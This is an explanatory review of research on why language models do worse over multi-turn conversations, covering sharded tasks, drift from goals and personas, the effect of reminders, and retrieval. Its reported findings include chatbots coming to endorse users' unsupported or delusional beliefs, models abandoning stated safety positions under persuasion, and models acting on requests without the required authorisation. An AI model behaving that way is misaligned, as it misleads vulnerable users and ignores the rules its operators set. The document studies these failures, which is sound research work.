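### Answering too soon

Laban and colleagues think that the model's earlier attempts, which remain in the old conversation, are a large part of the problem. On the maths and Python tasks, the average score was 31 when a model first gave a complete answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it first did so in the last fifth.

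In one of their examples, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries, without saying what the pastries were. The model made up four kinds, including a chocolate croissant, and added up their calories. Over several turns, the user then said that Andrew had baked 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, and how many calories each had. The model kept updating its invented pastries along with the real ones. It correctly worked out 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but never added them together, and gave 45,000 as its final answer.

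Answers also got longer as conversations went on. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer when they came from sharded conversations than when they were written from the original instruction, perhaps because they still contained code based on earlier guesses.

All of this evidence is correlational. A task that leads a model to answer early may also be harder in other ways, and several papers from 2026 dispute the cause.

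The summaries give some evidence of how models weigh old and new information in conversation. At each turn, the user supplied new documents and the model rewrote its summary. In the eighth version, 20% of the citations were to documents from the latest turn, 13% to those from the first turn, and only 8% each to those from the second and third. An even spread would be 12.5% per turn. A steady forgetting factor can't produce this pattern, because it would give the first documents the least weight. The first documents may have an advantage because the model has copied them from one summary to the next since the beginning.

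### Newer models

By 2026 the 15 models were out of date. The committee that gave the paper an Outstanding Paper award that April discussed this problem but judged that the conclusions still applied to current models (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, from February 2026, reports that the same researchers reran the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward and that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. It shrank most on Python, where some models lost only 10–20%. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks. The 39% drop is relative to the original instructions, while The Decoder describes the new comparison as one with all the shards in a single message. Relative to the single message, the 2025 drop was about 36%.

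Two studies from September 2026 used the same tasks with even newer models. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran all 627 instructions at τ = 0 and scored only the final answer. The average over the six tasks fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the 2025 test, so a large part of the apparent progress since then could come from differences between the tests. Within the newer test, GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was still about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's.

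Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, used 414 of the instructions, all from the four tasks with right or wrong answers. Over eight models, accuracy fell from 92% with one message to 55% over several turns. The group includes some small, older models, but two of the newer ones also lost a lot, except on Python:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several turns | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several turns |
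|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Maths problems | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Calls to software tools | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

On the database task, three of the eight models scored exactly 42.06% over several turns and two more scored 42.99%, a difference of one question in 107. Models of such different strength are unlikely to agree so closely by chance, so something in the test may be limiting them all.

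The two studies also disagree about GPT-5.6 Luna. It lost about 30 points on average over these four tasks in the second study, but it can't have lost more than about 21 on them in the first, unless it did better in conversation on captions or summaries. The gap is well established, since *TurnWise* (2026) also found one for GPT-5 Chat with a different benchmark, but its size depends a good deal on how the experimenters run the conversations.

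Training can narrow the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance. Chen and colleagues trained four open-weight models to predict in conversation what a copy without this training would predict from the complete task, which raised their accuracy by an average of 11 points. *Found in Conversation* (2026) concludes that a related method can largely close the gap, at least when the simulated user is cooperative and never retracts anything.

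### The task stays the same

The task never changes in a sharded conversation, although it can look like a case of changing data. The snowballs were melting from the start, but the user didn't mention it until later. In terms of the coin examples, there is only one coin, so the right forgetting factor is λ = 1. A model that gave less weight to old messages might lose the target of 60 snowballs.

Some extra error is unavoidable just after a rule changes without warning, but by the last turn of a sharded conversation, the prompt contains all the facts in the single message. The model's own replies add no facts about Jay, and an ideal predictor could ignore them. The same model's score on the single message therefore shows how much of the loss is avoidable.

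The prompt does change. If the model answers "three hours" after the fourth shard, that answer is still in the prompt when the fifth arrives. This resembles the problem of the two boxes, in which a model treats its own random choice as if an expert had made it. Similarly, the invented croissant began as a guess, and a few turns later the model was treating it as part of the task.

The prompt may also be unlike the training data, which Kamath and colleagues describe as mostly plain text or single exchanges. The sharded test can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar format from the effect of the model's own replies, and it doesn't measure how models respond to drifting statistics.

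Spreading a task over several turns doesn't always make models do worse, though. Laban and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate German documents into English, with two new sentences per turn, and neither model did worse than when it got the whole document at once. New sentences rarely change the right translation of earlier ones, so early translations usually stay correct, whereas one more fact in the snowball problem can change the whole answer. The measure of translation quality may also miss errors that span several sentences.

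### When the user really changes the task

Chen and colleagues test something closer to a changing rule. In one of their examples, a user working out the price of four bags suggests buying two instead, then accepts or rejects the idea in the next message. The right answer drops from $300 to $150 if the user accepts, and otherwise stays at $300.

Accepted changes to the task lowered accuracy by 5.6 points compared with an uninterrupted sharded conversation. Rejected changes lowered it by 8.1 points, even though they left the task unchanged. Two extra messages that only clarified a detail lowered it by 4.4 points. The drop therefore doesn't come mainly from switching to a new task. Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in force. When a rejected change turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer contained the rejected content 60%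 of the time. After an accepted change, 31% of the new errors contained the old requirement. A preference for recent information could explain the difference, because the rejected number appears later in the conversation than the correct one, but they don't test this.

Even when the whole exchange was in one message, a rejected proposal lowered accuracy by 7.5 points and an accepted one by 5.7, so part of the drop is not caused by spreading the task over turns. The losses added up in longer conversations, where four rejected proposals about the same detail lowered the accuracy of four models by an average of 21 points, compared with 8 points for four rounds of clarification.

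These users state every change in plain words, so the model has to keep track of which statements still apply. A model shown a series of coin flips has to infer any change from the flips alone.

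## October 2025: the claim that drift in dialogue levels off

Laban and colleagues' scores don't show whether a model moves steadily further from the user's goal over successive turns. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Drift No More?*. Drift here means a model's gradual departure from a user's goal that doesn't change. They report that drift settles at a finite level, and that reminding the model of the goal lowers that level. People often expect drift to build up without limit instead, because memory is imperfect and errors compound.

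### Distance from GPT-4.1

Dongre and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as their standard of good behaviour. At each turn, the tested model and GPT-4.1 get the same goal and the same conversation so far. The drift at that turn is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions:

D = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y)), summed over all tokens y,

where q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token y, and p(y) is GPT-4.1's. This is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by how often the tested model would choose each token, and it has no upper limit.

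Suppose a simulated airline customer has instructions not to reveal a date of birth, and the next reply can only reveal or withhold it. If the tested model reveals it with probability 0.5 and GPT-4.1 with probability 0.01, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6. If GPT-4.1's probability were also 0.5, the divergence would be 0, even though both models would break the instruction half the time.

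The measure therefore can't detect drift that the two models share. This is a real possibility, since GPT-4.1 also did much worse in Laban and colleagues' conversations. Divergence can also be high when nothing is wrong, because two models may word equally good replies differently. Dongre and colleagues call GPT-4.1 an anchor rather than the truth, and they also have another model rate each reply as a second measure.

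### A pull towards a level

Their theory is a recurrence, an equation that gives the next divergence from the current one:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ.

The term g(Dₜ) is the systematic change, ηₜ is bounded random noise, and δₜ is the effect of a reminder. An equilibrium D* is a level at which the expected change is zero. For example, if g(D) = −0.5 × (D − 15), the equilibrium is 15, and a divergence of 19 falls to 17 and then to 16 on average. This pull toward the equilibrium is called a restoring force. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the continuous version, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and contrasts it with Brownian motion. Brownian motion has no such pull, and its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time.

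An equilibrium doesn't have to attract. With g(D) = +0.5 × (D − 15), the level 15 is still an equilibrium, but a divergence of 16 grows to 16.5 and then to 17.25. The paper states that divergence converges if g is monotone and the noise is bounded, yet this runaway example meets both conditions. (Blumer and colleagues' proofs about convergence concern a different case, a model that keeps reading its own output.)

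Convergence requires something stronger, for instance that every turn multiplies the distance from D* by some c between 0 and 1. On that assumption, Dongre and colleagues give this bound:

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ cᵗ × |D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − c),

where ε is the largest possible noise and δ̄ the average strength of the reminders. The bound fails when reminders are stronger than the noise, which is the case in which the paper expects them to work. With c = 0.5, ε = 1, δ̄ = 2 and a starting distance of 10, the distance after four turns would be at most −1.4, and no distance can be negative. Under the same assumptions, a reminder of strength 2 at every turn would lower the level itself by 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4, and the noise would eventually keep the divergence within 2 of the new level.

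The recurrence also implies that a single reminder has a temporary effect. If a reminder lowers the divergence by 4, the reduction shrinks to 2 after one turn and 1 after two. Keeping the divergence lower would require reminders throughout the conversation, but the experiments used two per conversation.

### Rewriting and customer service

In the first experiment, models rewrote a passage at each of eight turns. The system prompt required exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words every time. The user asked for changes that conflicted with these rules, such as a more conversational style and then a personal anecdote. In an example with a limit of 130 words, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 170 words at turn 2, 160 at turn 3 and 125 after a reminder.

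The second experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The tested model played the customer, with a goal and a personality to keep to. OpenAI's o1 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted them. In half of the comparison, the experimenters restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. These are the averages over all turns:

| Model | Divergence, no reminders | Divergence, reminders | Rating, no reminders | Rating, reminders |
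|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Without reminders, the divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns. Reminders lowered it by 6–12% on average and raised the ratings by 0.5 to 0.7 points. But in some runs drift resumed after a reminder, as the recurrence would predict.

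Drift can level off while alignment is still poor. For example, a customer who forgets the goal at turn 2 and never recovers it is no longer drifting. Without reminders, all three models averaged below 3, the score for "partially aligned" on o1's scale.

The size of the divergence is harder to interpret. Llama and GPT-4.1 divide text into different tokens, and the paper doesn't explain how it matches them. It also reports a second set of results, with divergences between 0.21 and 0.53, in which reminders reduced divergence by a larger percentage. It doesn't explain why the two sets of results differ.

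### What the fitted line can show

To test for a restoring force, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from each turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b × Dₜ.

They take a negative slope b as evidence of a restoring force, because it means high values tend to be followed by falls. The estimated equilibrium is −a/b, where the line crosses zero. R² is the share of the variation in the changes that the line accounts for.

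| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Estimated level | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.96 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

All the slopes are negative, but rolls of a die would give a negative slope too. After a 6, the next roll is 2.5 lower on average, and after a 1 it is 2.5 higher. The line through these changes has a slope of −1 and crosses zero at 3.5, even though each roll doesn't depend on the one before and nothing pulls the die back to 3.5.

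The same holds for a divergence that varies independently around 15. The change is the next value minus the current one, and the two values are unrelated, so the expected slope is −1. Both values contribute equally to the variance of the change, but the line can account only for the current value's share, so R² is about 0.5. Llama 3.1 70B without reminders had a slope of −1.05, an R² of 0.49 and a level of 14.8, almost exactly what pure noise around 15 would give.

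Drift that was only noise around a constant level still wouldn't grow, but the fitted line can't establish even that. The rank correlations in the paper match values that seven data points can produce, and an eight-turn run has seven changes, so each line probably rests on seven points. With only seven points, a random walk also gives a negative slope, roughly −0.5 on average, even though it has no restoring force and no fixed level. A slow upward trend could also go undetected in the same data. Better evidence would come from pushing a conversation off course and measuring whether it returns over several turns, compared with similar undisturbed conversations.

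The fall from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B is this experiment's best evidence that reminders have an effect, but the slope of −2.44, taken literally, makes 17.6 an unstable equilibrium. Each turn would multiply the distance from equilibrium by 1 − 2.44 = −1.44, so a divergence 1 above the equilibrium would be 1.44 below it at the next turn, then 2.07 above it, moving further away each time. Most likely, seven points are too few for a reliable slope, and the plain average over the turns would be a safer measure. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated level rose slightly with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

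Dongre and colleagues observed that divergence didn't grow uncontrollably over about ten turns, even when the user kept adding conflicting requests. In the customer-service test, reminders helped all three models on both measures. Neither observation depends on the fitted lines. But they don't establish how drift would develop over fifty turns, or that anything in the model limits it.

### Longer conversations

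Ten turns is short for some uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used 20 turns and notes that many people's sessions with ChatGPT are far longer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) generated dialogues of over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chats. They assigned seven models characters such as HAL 9000 and a vampire, and tested the models at intervals during the dialogues.

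The models gradually lost their characters, faster when the user gave them ordinary tasks than when the user interviewed them in character. Their personality scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no character assigned. If this process levels off, it does so at the model's default behaviour, where the user's instruction no longer has much effect. A flat curve can therefore mean that the character is already gone. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports 100-turn tests in which accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns while a measure of reply stability rose.

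Debates between models also seem to settle. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate for 20 turns and represented each reply as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. When a model debated a copy of itself, the final replies fell in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, their replies moved towards each other, but unequally. Claude Haiku's partners shifted strongly towards it, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partners. The level at which drift settles in one kind of conversation may therefore not apply in another.

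*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) gives the clearest case of early levelling. Temkit asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether some code was ready for use. Before each question, the prompt contained 5 to 50 earlier judgments that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". This history moved the probability of the next answer by about five percentage points, and 50 judgments had no more effect than 5. Five one-sided judgments also had the same effect wherever they appeared in a window of 50, which a steady forgetting factor can't explain. Temkit relates the flat curve to Dongre and colleagues' equilibria, but the shortest history had 5 judgments, so the experiment doesn't show how the effect reached its level.

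In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models revise research proposals over six turns while the user asked for more novelty and more components. Adherence to the original requirements levelled off after turn 2, but the proposals kept getting more complex. Kruthof concludes that the equilibrium account fits only part of the results.

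Drift can follow different patterns in different models, even on the same measure. *Model vs. User* (2026) tracked how strongly replies expressed certain values over ten turns. One model's score dropped from 2.1 to below 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. Llama-70B's score fell steadily from 1.13 to 0.40, and Llama-8B's stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

The user's messages may explain much of this variety. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its usual assistant manner from other characters. Over up to 15 turns, models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, and moved away from it in therapy-like or philosophical ones. The latest user message predicted the model's position along this direction well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (R² of 0.10).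 If position depends mainly on the latest message, a steady level may reflect a steady topic more than a restoring force in the model.

### Changes in stated beliefs

A long exchange can also change the opinions a model expresses. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model, and then asked again. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. These figures are high partly because the researchers chose safety questions on which the models disagreed and had the partner argue for the other side. It also isn't always a fault for a model to change its position after hearing a good argument.

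They also tested models' behaviour by giving them tools whose use implied a position. Claude changed its choice of action in 40.0% of cases, more often than it changed its stated view. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, stated beliefs shifted early and then roughly settled, while behaviour kept changing. Tracking only stated beliefs would therefore have missed the later drift.

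Models also shifted after reading political texts, even when nobody argued with them. With conservative texts, the shift grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, it tended to appear early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive and had less room to shift. Removing the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the shift, so the models may have responded more to a text's general slant than to its specific evidence.

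*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) examined changes in the user's language. A language model imitated Reddit users and talked with chatbots for 34 turns. When the imitated person had often posted about delusion-related experiences, the simulated user's language became progressively more delusional in tone. For other users, it stayed level or became less so. Simulated users are a weak guide to what happens to real people, but the difference between the two groups is evidence against drift following the same curve in all conversations.

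### How much reminders help

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of reminders than Dongre and colleagues did. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, 14 of them by the student. Every four turns, four models rated the student's recent messages for 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54.

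Without intervention, the score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. It dropped fastest at the start but was still falling at turn 28. (It can't go below 0, so it would have to level off eventually even if the student lost every symptom.) Leins and colleagues compared several remedies by how much they slowed the decline after turn 8:

| Remedy | Reduction in rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder of the persona | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
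| Full description of the persona again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| New instruction about the symptoms that had changed | 87% | 18.9 |
| None | – | 7.6 |

The ranges cover two schedules, one fixed and one that intervened only when the score had moved far enough. The second had no overall advantage over the first. Tailoring the instruction to what had changed seems to have helped much more, although the comparison was exploratory and the tailored instruction differed from the others in several ways.

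The fixed messages had brief effects, as the recurrence predicts. On the fixed schedule, the score stayed about level over intervals with an intervention and fell by about 5 points over the others, though the steep early decline exaggerates this difference. The message was also visible to the model for only one reply. Leins and colleagues suggest that drift may have levelled off in Dongre and colleagues' test because a customer-service agent keeps asking about the customer's goal, whereas the friend never mentioned the student's persona.

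Information about the current state also helped in the delusion study, where the rise was much smaller when the chatbot was told how delusional the user's latest language was. Restating the same safety message may add less. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would come to endorse a user's unsupported beliefs over 12 turns. Regular prompts to stay grounded lowered the endorsement score by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention. The pilot found no difference between these prompts and a single safety instruction. Because it used nine simulated users and automated judges, it can't settle whether repetition is worthwhile, but it shows why a test of reminders should compare them with a single instruction.

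Models can also stop following new instructions sooner than the original ones. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) summarises a test called SEQUOR, in which models had to follow a user's requirements for 50 turns. Between the first and last turns, compliance fell by more than 11% for a single requirement and by more than 38% for several at once. Replacing a requirement midway restored the initial level, but compliance then declined faster than before.

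To test whether reminders work because the model has forgotten the goal, Kruthof asked models, in a side conversation, to restate the requirements they were working under. They did so almost perfectly, yet their proposals often departed from those requirements. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this happened in 8% of GPT-5.4's runs and 93% of Llama 3.3 70B's, mostly because the model stretched a requirement rather than plainly breaking it. Pausing to have the model reflect on the original brief helped some models and not others. Where it didn't help, the requirements were still available, but the user's repeated requests for something newer and bigger apparently influenced the proposal more.

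## 2026: competing explanations of failure across turns

Laban and colleagues showed that models do worse when a task arrives over several turns, but their experiments did not establish why. During 2026, researchers tested four possible causes. A model may be misled by its own earlier replies, misread what an incomplete request asks for, or answer before it has enough information. Rewording one request as several messages may also remove something that the model, or a search engine it uses, needs. Each cause suggests a remedy, but most of the remedies also remove another cause, which makes it hard to tell from the results which cause was responsible.

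### Deleting the model's replies

If a model's earlier replies mislead it, removing them from the prompt should improve its accuracy. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* on 103 of the sharded maths problems. They ran each problem once with the whole conversation in the prompt and once with a short placeholder in place of every earlier reply. Removing the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the problems the model solved only with the placeholders, an earlier reply had contained an invented detail or a faulty argument. One such argument had led the model to declare the problem impossible.

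The test may understate the effect because the version without replies included an instruction to focus only on the user's latest message, which in a sharded problem contains just one of the facts.

A model can solve a sharded maths problem without its earlier replies, but real conversations may depend on them. Huang and colleagues took 350 conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges each from two public collections. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the users' later messages with different amounts of history, and GPT-5 compared each answer with one based on the full conversation. The table counts the models that did as well with less history, allowing for a small deficit.

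| History in the prompt | Quality of the answer | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

This is partly because 36% of the later messages were new requests that needed no history. Deletion does harm when a user refers to something the model wrote. In one conversation, the user asked for references and then complained that the second one didn't work. To understand the complaint, the model needed its reply listing the references, but none of its other replies.

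The replies in this comparison came from logs of commercial models such as GPT-4. When the tested models were given their own replies instead, the result reversed for GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, which had done better with the logged replies but did better without their own. The quality of the replies may therefore matter more than who wrote them.

To see how earlier replies cause errors, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 answers by GPT-5.2. In 104 of them, it found something wrongly carried over from an earlier reply. For example, a user asked for code to plot data with UMAP and later asked for code that used another method, t-SNE. The t-SNE code kept a setting that belonged to UMAP.

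They then replaced the earlier replies in 96 of these cases with unrelated text of the same length and generated the answers again. None of the new answers had the problem, so the length of the prompt can't be the whole cause. But the test partly guarantees this result, because an answer can't repeat a false fact from a reply that has been removed. Some of the errors might also have disappeared in a second run with the original replies.

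Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Hy-MultiTurn* that deleting the assistant's earlier replies from the prompt helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Their benchmark has 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch at turn 2 and asks for flowers at turn 45, and the model has to remember the cat and avoid lilies, which are poisonous to cats. Keeping the replies helped models remember the early detail on tasks of this kind. In another conversation, the user changes a subscription price from 99 to 79, then to 129, and finally back to 99. Deleting the replies reduced errors on such tasks, probably because old replies repeat outdated values.

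### Rewriting the request

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models can still do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. They split a model's behaviour into two parts:

p(reply | conversation) = Σ p(reply | intent) × p(intent | conversation), summed over all possible intents.

The first factor is the ability to carry out a clear request, which Liu and colleagues take to be intact because the same models do well when the request comes complete in one message. The second is the ability to work out the request from the conversation. When details are missing, a model fills them in with what a typical user would want. They consider this reasonable, since training rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones. Problems start when the user's next message adds a detail without correcting the guess,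 and the model treats the guess as approved.

Their remedy is a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant then answers this request. The mediator follows a few general rules, which another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks. These are the average scores on the four tasks with right or wrong answers:

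| Model | Complete request | Several turns | Several turns with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The 91.1 is the average of GPT-5.2's four task scores; the paper prints 92.7.) The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss for each model. It helped most with calls to software tools, where scores rose by 40 points or more. Maths scores rose by 8 to 13 points. Liu and colleagues put the shards in a logical order, and the models' scores still fell a great deal, so a confusing order of facts can't be the main cause of the losses in the original experiment.

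However, the gains don't show that misread intent is the cause. With the mediator, the assistant's input no longer includes its earlier replies, and all the facts are in one message. One of the mediator's rules is to use only what the user provided and ignore the AI's responses. We would expect the same improvement if the earlier replies were the cause.

A useful control would be to paste the user's messages together without interpreting them. Laban and colleagues did something close to this when they put all the shards in one message. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on the same four tasks, about ten points more than with the mediator. The two tests differ in their details, but the comparison provides no evidence that interpreting the user helps more than just collecting the facts.

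The theoretical part of the argument has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues reason that a vague message leaves out information that even a larger model can't recover. This is true of the first message in a sharded conversation, but by the last message the user has stated everything, and the mediator can work only because of that. The argument applies better to people who never state some of their requirements, for whom a record of past conversations might help. The simulated users in the benchmark all behave in much the same way, so the experiment can't test this.

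Liu and colleagues also compared the mediator with two ways of helping a model remember. With GPT-4o-mini, a summary of the conversation raised the average score from 53.6 to 54.7, but lowered the score on database queries from 52.5 to 44.9. Mem0, which stores facts and retrieves them later, raised the average to 56.5. The researchers conclude that forgetting is not the main problem.

One-sentence summaries did much better in the real conversations, but there they replaced only the assistant's replies and left the user's words unchanged. So what a summary keeps may matter more than how short it is. The choice of what to keep also arises in MT-OSC, another method that condenses the conversation history.

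### Waiting until there is enough information

Laban and colleagues found that conversations usually went worse when the model answered early. If the early answer is the cause, preventing it should help. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues tested this in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (October 2026), using 423 conversations about maths, Python functions and short descriptions of data. They labelled 1,661 points in them according to whether the user had yet given enough information for an answer.

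They first looked for a signal of missing information inside the models, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states. Probes trained to recognise unanswerable single questions did poorly in conversation, and in most cases would have classified the information as sufficient one or two turns too soon. Probes trained on conversations scored about 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages scored 0.91, so the probes may detect little beyond what the wording already reveals.

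They then used the probe to control when the model answered. Whenever the probe indicated that information was missing, the model had to ask a clarifying question, and a simulated user replied with a fact that hadn't come up yet. For comparison, they also used the true labels to trigger the questions, or had the model keep asking until the user had nothing left to add. In another condition, the user restated everything at the end. The table shows the share of conversations that were successful.

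| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Questions triggered by the probe | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Questions triggered by the true labels | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Questions until nothing is left to add | 82.0% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 91.5% |
| User restates everything | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

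Without intervention, more than 90% of the conversations contained a premature answer. The probe cut this share from 98% to 43% for Qwen, yet Qwen's success rate fell. Even when the true labels triggered the questions, Qwen did worse than with no intervention.

When the probe missed a case and the model answered too soon, the conversation still ended with a correct answer about as often as others did, within four percentage points. Kamiński and colleagues explain that the models revised their answers once the remaining facts arrived.

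This result conflicts with the correlation that Laban and colleagues found between early answers and low scores. It comes from an intervention, so it is better evidence about these models, which all have 12 billion parameters or fewer. But the intervention makes a second change to the conversation by putting a question where the answer would have been.

Waiting to answer still seems to have some value. All four models improved when they kept asking questions until the user had nothing left to add. Answering later may have helped, or the extra questions may have drawn out details that were useful but not strictly necessary. A real chatbot couldn't follow this rule exactly, because it can't determine when the user has finished.

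The Hy-MultiTurn benchmark includes a more persistent form of the problem. In one task, a drug company may quarantine a batch only after a formal trigger, such as a failed laboratory test or a signed order. The user mentions a temperature screenshot and an unsigned draft, neither of which counts, and then asks for a list of quarantine actions. The model should report the situation without writing the list. On tasks of this kind, the best of 22 model configurations scored 64.8 out of 100 and the worst scored 49.8.

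Longer reasoning hardly helped on these tasks. It changed the scores of the five models that Ye and colleagues tested with and without it by between −1.4 and +2.6 points, while raising their overall scores by 7 to 14 points. Leaving out the assistant's earlier replies also made little difference, so those replies are unlikely to be a cause of these failures.

In these tasks, unlike sharded ones, the user has already supplied the relevant facts, and those facts are a reason not to act. The error may come from a general readiness to do what the user asks. It can also do more harm than a premature sum, because the model can correct the sum at the next turn, but a quarantine notice may already have gone out.

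### Rewording and retrieval

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the best passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In such a system, a conversation can fail before the model reads anything. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, give the example of a user who wants to know who married a man who starred in *Marcus Welby, M.D.* When the question is spread over several turns, the user first asks who married someone, then says that the man starred in something, and only then gives the title. The first two messages contain almost nothing a search engine can use.

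In September 2026, Handa and Azad reported on 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten language models, built from 750 questions that require facts from several documents. As in the original sharded test, they compared the complete question first with all its pieces in one message, to measure the effect of rewording, and then with the pieces over several turns, to measure the effect of spreading the question out. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. Negative numbers in the table mean that part of the loss was recovered. The search used all the user's messages so far.

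| Retrieval method | Score on complete question | Lost by rewording | Lost by spreading over turns | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense retrieval | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| ToG-2 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| LightRAG | 36.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| No retrieval | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

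Rewording hurt BM25 most, because it matches words. Its top five results included 46% of the passages needed for the answer when it was given the complete question, but only 19% when it was given the question in pieces within one message. Spreading the pieces over several turns helped, because each turn triggered another search. Rewording did little harm to HippoRAG, ToG-2 and LightRAG, probably because they first have a language model pick out the names or keywords in the question.

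Laban and colleagues had found that rewording lowers performance by only about 5% when the prompt contains everything the model needs. The two results are compatible because a language model can usually interpret a clumsy version of a question, but some search methods can't use it to find the right documents.

Finding the documents doesn't remove the loss. Handa and Azad compared pairs of runs in which all the supporting passages were found with both the complete question and the conversation. The conversations still scored 62.1, against 73.7 for the complete questions. They interpret this as a failure to combine evidence that arrives at different turns.

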